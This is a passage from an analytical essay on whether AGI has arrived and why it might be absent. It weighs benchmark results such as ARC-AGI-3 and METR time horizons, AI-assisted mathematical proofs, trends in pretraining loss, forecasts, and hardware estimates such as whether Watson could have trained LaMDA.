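Vannacci (2026) raises a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, published in *Nature*, arguing that comparing the outputs of people and machines treats both as black boxes when only people are. We don't fully know how human minds produce behaviour, so we have no alternative to calling it intelligence. We built language models, and we know that they work by statistical prediction of text. Vannacci thinks this explains what they do without appealing to intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism can't explain.

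No machine could pass that test, because a computer's mechanism always accounts for what it does. People would fail too if neuroscientists ever finished explaining the brain. "Statistical prediction of text" also explains little about a correct proof, just as "neurons firing" explains little about a chess move. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that nobody has a detailed account of how these abilities arose. Vannacci's reply may be stronger on the question of whether models understand anything, but the definitions above are about what a system can do.

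### GPT-6 Astra and the two scores

Brockman emphasized Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation made up of small turn-based games with no instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, and then reach the goal. People with no preparation solved all 135 environments, while the best AI model scored 0.37% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

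Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which rewards learning with few actions. On each level, the score is

$$\left(\frac{\text{actions a person needed}}{\text{actions the AI needed}}\right)^2$$

with a maximum of 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1%, not 10%. At launch the person in the formula was the second-best of ten first-time players, so an ordinary human player wouldn't have scored 100% either.

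By the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra then scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. The difference lies in the harness, the software around a model that determines what it can use and what it remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it carries over only the model's own notes from one move to the next. The other harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

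Memory made more difference to Astra's score than reasoning effort did. With OpenAI's features and reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness with reasoning at maximum. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol got that score on the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. Sol's score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with the company's own features, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

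The 99.9% result probably isn't cheating. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, rules out harnesses built for the test but accepts general features that any customer can switch on. The people who played the games also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, while the standard harness is more like asking someone to play with no memory except a notepad. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with that. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system with its built-in tools, which seems the better rule for deciding whether an AGI exists anywhere. They admit that their rule has the awkward effect of making a model more or less intelligent depending on the software around it.

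ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. The result is significant because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize had warned from the start that a perfect score would not be proof. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says the benchmark measures only one part of intelligence. Companies can also prepare for a benchmark's format once it is public. Claude Opus 5, which came out after ARC-AGI-3, improved on its predecessor far less on a private set of puzzle games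 called Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. When one of the Witness games combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor.

Later models have nearly closed the question of whether AI can do ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports results from December:

| Model | Standard harness | Company's own features |
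|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Astra's other results are uneven. The AGI Society's review reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. This profile would be very unusual in a human employee. The review compares Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence, from Turing's imitation game onwards, and notes that none is generally accepted. The tests include ten varied tasks proposed by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who treated success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to those tasks when Huang made his claim.

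### What the proofs add

In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's blog post *AI #196*. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since 1979. The next day, OpenAI settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices and beat the fast Fourier transform, a signal-processing method that had stood for over sixty years. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes these results.

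Musk made his claim about superintelligence in response to the Riemann proof. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere, despite billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot can come close to what an eight-year-old does without training. One reader objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another that self-driving cars already carry paying customers.

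LeCun's examples are evidence against AGI in Hassabis's sense, which includes physical skill. They are much weaker evidence under the DeepMind levels or Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, which exclude it. His remark about 20 hours of practice is harder to dismiss because it concerns how much experience a system needs to learn. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, similarly complains that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet. Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer actions than people did, but only after an enormous amount of training on other things.

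The proofs add almost nothing to a model's generality score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, which measures what well-educated adults can do. In 2025, GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and was missing only three points for on-the-spot reasoning. A model with those scores could prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is far beyond what well-educated adults can do, and gain at most three points out of a hundred for those two abilities.

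The proofs matter more under definitions of AGI that require genius. Chen and colleagues put revolutionary breakthroughs in their top tier, and Astra's contemporaries have now produced some, at least within mathematics. Hassabis said in January that solving a conjecture was a much smaller achievement than coming up with a great one. It is now harder to dismiss AI's mathematics on that ground, because several of the November results share a framework from the geometry of tensors. Root.cz takes this as a sign that AI is creating general mathematical tools as well as solving individual problems. A new tool is closer to the invention Hassabis was asking for than a solved problem is. It is still not a new theory of physics, and ARC Prize is now designing its next benchmark around what it calls the "invention gap".

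Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof with Claude, so the proof is not evidence of what Claude would have done without him. The achievements also came from different systems. Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, Astra played the games, and OpenAI credited an unreleased model more capable than Astra with the proof it announced about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The AGI Society notes that no single system can necessarily do everything that several can do between them.

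Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Yet a system that can do whatever he can do at a computer, but faster, would satisfy some of the definitions above.

### One system, three answers

Aguilera Briones systematically tested the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he checked it against five families of definition. The claim held under the family based only on performance but failed under three others, including Hendrycks and colleagues' test scores and Chollet's efficiency of learning. He couldn't decide whether it held under the economic family because he lacked evidence about whether AI was replacing labour.

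The same exercise with Astra shows what happens to Cogliati's question. Suppose someone asks where all the AGIs are.

Astra meets Chen and colleagues' definition of AGI, and anyone with an account can use it in a browser. It converses and reasons at the level of an expert across many fields, and Chen and colleagues thought that weaker models already qualified. By their definition, people have already observed AGI and use it for routine tasks such as filling in spreadsheets, so there is no absence to explain.

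Nobody can say whether AGI has already been observed under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has a test of such work, GDPval, but it reported no result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench is not encouraging, and a model without a body can't outperform humans at physical work such as nursing. AGI's apparent absence may only reflect a missing measurement, so it would be odd to explain it with aliens or simulators.

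By Hassabis's definition, no AGI has been observed, just as none had been in 2024. Astra hasn't produced a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, and it can't play tennis.

Other definitions fall in between. Legg denies that anyone has reached even minimal AGI, and his test, a months-long search for weak points, is demanding. Walsh strongly expects that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, and one such finding might be enough to fail Legg's test. "Competent AGI" depends on comparisons with skilled adults like those Burnell and colleagues want to make.

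So the question remains only for definitions that require either no large gaps or the full range of human achievement. All the premises of Cogliati's argument have to use the same definition. His claim that the Watson computer of 2011 could have trained an early language model supports the hardware premise only if an early language model counts as AGI. On a definition that loose, AGI has since arrived and people have noticed, which leaves the historical question of why it took roughly a decade after Watson. On a strict definition, the hardware premise has to rest on his other claim, that a large supercomputer could emulate a human brain. The paradox doesn't follow if the hardware premise uses the loose definition and the claim that AGI has not been observed uses the strict one.

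The absence of AGI under the strict definition isn't very surprising either. Davidson's demanding standard for AGI is closer to Hassabis's definition than to Chen and colleagues', so his central estimate, an 81% chance of no AGI after seventy years, applies to the strict version of the question, which is still open.

Under a strict definition, the stranger explanations must also be consistent with the systems that already exist. If something prevents AGI, it has not prevented people from building machines that prove the Riemann hypothesis. If AGI kills everyone who sees it, it must be more capable than Astra, which a great many people have seen and survived.

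## Nobody has programmed it yet

If AGI means something stricter than what Astra can do, the simplest explanation for its absence is that nobody has found the right algorithms, data or training methods, though the hardware may be sufficient. In *AGI Fermi Paradox*, Cogliati reasoned that Frontier, a supercomputer that could probably emulate a human brain, would probably become an AGI if it ran the right algorithms.

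One way to distinguish this explanation from a shortage of computing power is to ask whether a perfect programmer, who knows the best possible program for any purpose, could build an AGI on today's machines. If so, people lack the knowledge to build one, and if not, the machines are too weak. The two explanations overlap in practice, because a faster computer would help real researchers search for the program even if the perfect programmer could do without it.

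### Better programs for the same machine

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as they can, comes close to measuring the value of knowledge alone. The task and hardware stay the same, so only the training method can improve. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the training time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in 2026, through 82 improvements that multiplied the speed by 33. The time halved roughly every five months.

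The perfect programmer would have trained the model in under two minutes on the first day, but everyone else had to work out how. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours. A 33-fold gain is about 350 of those steps, or 5,600 hours, which is nearly three years of full-time work for one person. METR considers the estimate very uncertain, but two of the most active contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

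This example shows how AGI could be possible on existing hardware and still be years away, but it leaves out most of the difficulty. The contestants knew exactly what they were aiming for and could check within minutes whether an idea had helped. Nobody has a comparable test for AGI, and we can't infer from a 33-fold gain on a small model whether a program for AGI would run on today's machines.

### Fifteen years of partial success

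If AGI is absent because we don't yet know how to build it, progress since Watson in 2011 should be visible, because many people are looking for better methods and publishing what they find. Progress should also be fairly gradual, because the ideas come one at a time, and uneven, because an idea that solves one problem may do nothing for the next. Systems should become general in some respects long before they are general in all of them.

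Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone in 2013 could have projected speech recognition scores two years ahead, but could not have guessed that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. By 2018, language models beat people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. OpenAI's GPT-2 could then just about write a coherent paragraph. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step.

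METR has the best-known measure of the later part of this history. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The researchers first timed human experts on each task and then gave the same tasks to the models. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results, which are for software tasks:

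| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an update to those measurements, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models.

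These numbers are less exact than they look. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, leaving few that could set an upper limit on its ability. The low end of that interval would mean a doubling every 5.6 months, and the high end every 3.5 months. The problem got worse with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had reached about 16 hours by May 2026. By November, the abilities that matter for AI research had become even harder to measure, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

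Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several kinds of curve to each of four capability metrics and checks which curve best predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four metrics show strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One would expect a new method to have this effect if progress had been limited by missing methods.

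### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI released figures that go deeper into how its models improved. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good answers, and this is the stage that produces reasoning models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the pretraining loss of the company's models, measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss is

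$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the sample and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to token i before seeing it. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 40%. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another at a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%, only ten percentage points above GPT-3.5. OpenAI admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

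Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes one year at the new rate.

The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet METR's time horizon rose from four minutes to about six hours over the same period. Most of that improvement must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Lorica (2026) gives a cleaner comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability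 score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

A perfect programmer in 2023 could therefore have got far more out of a model as good as GPT-4. The ability was within reach, and people didn't yet know how to train for it. (Reinforcement learning takes computing power too, so knowledge doesn't deserve all the credit.)

People disagree about why the loss began to fall faster in 2026. OpenAI mostly credits long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent AI that helped with the work. The LessWrong user gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) thinks the default explanation should be that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. For example, OpenAI may not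 have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which could make the early progress look slower than it was.

General capability indices, however, don't show the same break. METR hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If gw is right, the 2026 acceleration is partly a one-off and shouldn't be extrapolated far into the future. Either way, better methods and bigger computers are enough to explain it.

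### What the systems still lack

The explanation that nobody has programmed AGI yet would be more useful if it specified what is missing. The capabilities most often named are reliability, the ability to keep learning, and the judgement to do original research.

Marcus stresses reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* he points out that METR's headline figure requires a model to succeed only half the time and only at software, and that the horizon for 80% success is much shorter. He adds that a software engineer's real job may be to oversee projects that last months or years. Long jobs punish small errors severely. If a job has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, it will get through the whole job without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. (This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them, and the better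 systems do catch some of their own.)

The same arithmetic explains how steady improvement can feel sudden to users. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, the OpenAI researcher describes how lower error rates at each step moved the company's tools past the point where they became useful in practice.

Tests probably overstate how far this has gone. METR's *Notes* for March 2026 reports that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's automatic tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI at work, and finds that it manages much shorter tasks there than the benchmarks imply. The length of the tasks it could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had projected. Part of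 the reason may be that real work, as Lee notes, often involves other people, changing goals, and disagreement about whether the result is any good.

Learning on the job is a different problem. Developers normally stop changing a model once they have trained it, so anything it picks up in a conversation is lost unless software saves it as text and shows it to the model again. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Better note-keeping has partly made up for this, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest, but those games are short. A new employee who read a thick diary every morning could get a lot done, but would still be at a disadvantage against a colleague who had learned the job. Reliability has clearly improved in 2026, but there is little evidence that anyone has solved the problem of learning on the job.

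METR tested six models on original research by giving them the NanoGPT contest. The models started from a record that people had already optimised heavily, and could spend up to $10,000 per run. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 would get them about 4%. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

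That was in July, and METR has since investigated how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises the findings. Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic removed some of the key findings from the public version, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

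The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a good objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled, but in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had started to train reasoning models. Anthropic's acceleration looks much the same and came about a year later, so perhaps Anthropic had begun using the same method. We can't tell from the public data. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts, because adopting an existing method speeds up progress once, while AI that improves AI could speed it up repeatedly.

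### When the missing pieces might arrive

The best-known current forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two events. The first is the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is the arrival of an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to the stricter definitions of AGI.

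They relied most on METR's Anthropic report, from which they calculate that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They then extended several trends. For example, Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI has automated point to late 2027, and researchers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. METR (2026) urges great caution about such self-reports, which range from about 2 times to about 4 times.

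In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting to the evidence.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| thezvi, late 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
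| Thomas Kwa of METR, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | Around 2032 |

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. Kwa's forecast was made before the Anthropic report and uses a deliberately simple model.

Davidson's isolated observer, who knows only that seventy years of effort have failed, would give AGI about a 1 in 370 chance of arriving in the next year. Lifland and colleagues give a probability more than a hundred times as high for a period of a little over a year. The difference comes entirely from looking at the systems themselves, and it depends on extending trends only a year or two old. The same group had moved its dates later the previous winter. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported then that the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected AI to reach the key milestones around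 2030, and that the group's model put superintelligence in 2034.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what time horizon on these charts would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. If they are right, we can't predict when AGI will arrive from the trend in task lengths alone, even if the trend is real.

### Does "not yet" explain anything?

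Forecasts of AGI can move by several years within a few months, so an obvious objection is that "Nobody has programmed it yet" doesn't seem to explain why AGI is absent at any particular date. The same explanation would have fitted its absence in 1960 and in 2011, fits it now, and would still fit it in 2100.

The phrase "not yet" deserves this criticism on its own. But the claim that people lack particular methods implies more than the absence of AGI. If it is true, new methods should make existing machines more capable, as they did in the NanoGPT contest. Other laboratories should also be able to repeat a success once they know how, which nostalgebraist says happened with reasoning models. AI could easily have made no progress for fifteen years on machines that experts considered adequate, and then "not yet" would have been a poor excuse.

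A missed forecast would be only weak evidence against the ordinary explanation. Lifland and colleagues give a chance of between 35% and 65% that 2027 will end without an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. If it does, the odds of an explanation that guaranteed this outcome, such as a flawless preventer, would rise by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.9 relative to the ordinary one. Someone who began with odds of 1,000 to one in favor of the ordinary explanation would still have odds of at least 350 to one.

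A ten-year halt in every measure of general ability would be much more damaging to this explanation if companies had kept buying more chips and hiring more researchers, nobody had ordered a slowdown, and nobody could find a technical cause. The damage would be greater still if laboratories using different methods all got stuck at the same level. The explanation would also be weakened if a system learned on the job, rarely made mistakes and did original research, but still failed to be general in some way that nobody could identify. The pieces now thought to be missing would then be in place, and anyone defending the explanation would have to propose new ones.

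Someone who followed only the pretraining loss might have thought that such a halt had begun in 2023. OpenAI's loss hardly moved for almost three years, despite enormous spending. gw attributes this to an ordinary failure to scale up pretraining, which OpenAI eventually fixed. Meanwhile, reasoning models kept the other measures rising.

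## Computers are not powerful enough

The last explanation on Cogliati's list is that computers are too weak for AGI, or at least too weak to make creating one easy. This could mean any of three things:

1. No existing computer could run an AGI, even if somebody supplied the finished program.
2. Existing computers could run an AGI, but they are too slow to train one, or to test enough methods to find one that works.
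3. No computer that people could ever build would produce an AGI.

We need different evidence to estimate how much computation it takes to run a general intelligence and how much it takes to find one. The human brain, for example, gives us a fair idea of the first but a much poorer idea of the second. Cogliati argues, using a ranked series of five machines, that computers passed the necessary level years ago.

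### From the Commodore 64 to Frontier

*AGI Fermi Paradox* gives the memory and speed of each machine and a view on whether it could run an AGI:

| Computer | Memory | FLOP/s | Could it run an AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 2.5 × 10<sup>4</sup> | Probably impossible |
| Cray-1 | 8 MiB | 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> | Unlikely to be easy |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | 4 GiB | 1.35 × 10<sup>10</sup> | Probably, with clever enough programming |
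| Watson (2011) | 16 TiB | 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> | Probably |
| Frontier | 9 PiB | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | Very likely, with the right algorithms |

Cogliati describes each machine as about a thousand times more powerful than the one before, but the Raspberry Pi is only 84 times faster than the Cray-1, and Frontier is 15,000 times faster than Watson.

In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, Cogliati argues that the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, has too little memory for AGI. A list of 10,000 English words takes up 75,880 bytes, but the whole machine has only 65,536. A crude physical simulation wouldn't fit either. Tracking a block of 10 × 10 × 10 particles, with nine 4-byte numbers for each particle at the start and nine at the end, takes 1,000 × 9 × 2 × 4 = 72,000 bytes. A program that can neither speak fluently nor predict its surroundings is hardly an AGI, although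 Cogliati acknowledges that compression or a disk drive would loosen these limits.

No such simple argument rules out the Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1975, so Cogliati relies on experience. People have had this much computing power for half a century, and almost any programmer who wanted it has had it since desktop computers caught up in the late 1990s. Cogliati also considers the Cray-1 roughly equal to the brain of a fruit fly, which has about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses (connections between neurons), and no animal with a brain that small has evolved general intelligence.

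This argument treats the absence of AGI as evidence that a computer is too weak. If that inference is fair for the Cray-1, it should also apply, more weakly, to Watson, which is fifteen years old. The absence also shows only that AGI isn't easy to build on such a machine. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, who wouldn't be surprised if people eventually found a way to run AGI on a home computer from 1995, though it might take a hundred or a thousand years.

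The Raspberry Pi is a cheap hobby computer that can run language models about as good as GPT-3. Cogliati doesn't think ordinary language models are AGIs, but they behave intelligently enough that he finds it hard to believe real intelligence needs more computing power than they use. He goes further with Watson, which he says could have trained such a model as well as run it.

### Could Watson have trained LaMDA?

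According to Cogliati, Google trained its conversational language model LaMDA at 123 teraFLOP/s (123 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s) for 57.7 days. Watson ran at 80 teraFLOP/s, so on those figures it would have needed about three months (57.7 × 123/80 days) to train LaMDA.

The numbers come from Google's own paper, *LaMDA* (2022), but 123 teraFLOP/s is the speed of one chip. Google used 1,024 chips, at 56.5% of their full speed. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is

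$$0.565\times(123\times10^{12})\times1024\times(57.7\times86{,}400)\approx3.55\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Cogliati's version leaves out the number of chips and so understates the work by a factor of nearly 600. At full speed, Watson would have needed

$$\frac{3.55\times10^{23}}{80\times10^{12}}\approx4.4\times10^{9}\ \text{seconds}\approx140\ \text{years}$$

Frontier would need about three and a half days. The same sum works for other models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the computation that went into several of them:

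| Model | Training FLOP | Time on Watson | Time on Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, Google's figure | 3.55 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 140 years | 3.4 days |
| LaMDA, higher figure | 5.54 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 220 years | 5.3 days |
| GPT-3, full size | 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 124 years | 3 days |
| GPT-3, small version | 2.38 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 11 months | 33 minutes |

The higher figure for LaMDA matches a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token of training text. All these times are optimistic, because no computer runs at full speed throughout. At the 56.5% of full speed that Google achieved, Watson would have needed 250 years to train LaMDA, and Frontier six days.

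So the claim about Watson is wrong by a wide margin. In a year, Watson could have trained the small version of GPT-3, which has 1.3 billion parameters, compared with LaMDA's 137 billion. Nobody in 2011 could have trained LaMDA on Watson, but the machine could easily have run a trained copy. The parameters take up about 550 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, a small part of Watson's memory. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so Watson could in theory have produced nearly 300 tokens a second.

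Even if the puzzle does not begin with Watson, a sufficient computer existed by 2012, only a year later than Cogliati thought. Training LaMDA within a year takes a sustained 1.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give the speed of Japan's K computer, then the fastest in the world, as 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, so it could have trained LaMDA in about 410 days at full speed. But its owners would have had to give up all other work on it for that time to train a kind of model that nobody yet knew how to design.

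A machine of Watson's class is a better guide to what many different groups could have tried. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers became ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, a 140-fold improvement takes a little over 14 years, so Watson's successors could not have trained LaMDA in a year until around 2025. Google trained it sooner by using a thousand chips at once.

If a model like LaMDA is the standard, the decade between Watson and the first good language models needs no special explanation. The puzzle is also weaker under stricter definitions of AGI. With a 10% chance of success in the first year, Davidson's formula gave a 38% chance of no AGI in the fifteen years since Watson. If adequate hardware has been in use only since LaMDA, about five years have passed, and the chance rises to 9/14, or 64%.

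### How much computation a mind takes

Cogliati's other calculation uses the futurist Ray Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed. Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, though he thought this might be too high. Frontier is 60 times faster than this estimate, but Watson is 250 times slower. Without the mistake about LaMDA, Cogliati's figures give little reason to think that Watson could run an AGI, unless an AGI can work with much less computation than a brain.

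Steve Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC from 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AGI that works at human speed and is as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. He allows a few years for making the program efficient. The card does about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, almost exactly as much as Watson.

Byrnes starts from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of Carlsmith's methods counts the spikes, or brief electrical pulses, that pass through synapses:

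$$\underbrace{10^{14}\text{–}10^{15}}_{\text{synapses}}\times\underbrace{0.1\text{–}1}_{\text{spikes per second}}\times\underbrace{1\text{–}100}_{\text{FLOP per spike}}=10^{13}\text{–}10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

Byrnes prefers the low end of each range, 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and one FLOP per spike. He thinks one FLOP is enough because some neurons plausibly do little more with their inputs than a few ANDs and ORs. He also argues that copying a brain neuron by neuron is an inefficient way to reproduce what it does. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them.

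Old video games illustrate how much more computing power a perfect imitation needs than an imperfect one. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to make a perfect imitation run in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Yet 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s ran imperfect imitations that were good enough to play. Byrnes allows for perhaps a 100-fold reduction in computing power on this basis, though he admits he doesn't justify the number. He concludes that 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit.

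Byrnes's case is weaker on memory. He first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, despite its 100 trillion synapses. After a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books, or perhaps 3 gigabytes of text, Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes but kept his conclusion. The RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of its own memory, so an AGI that needed the full 100 would have to fetch some information from elsewhere. That may be tolerable, because people don't search everything they know for every thought either. Jacob Cannell, whom Byrnes consulted, thinks that training an AGI would take about 1,000 such cards, because of memory rather than speed.

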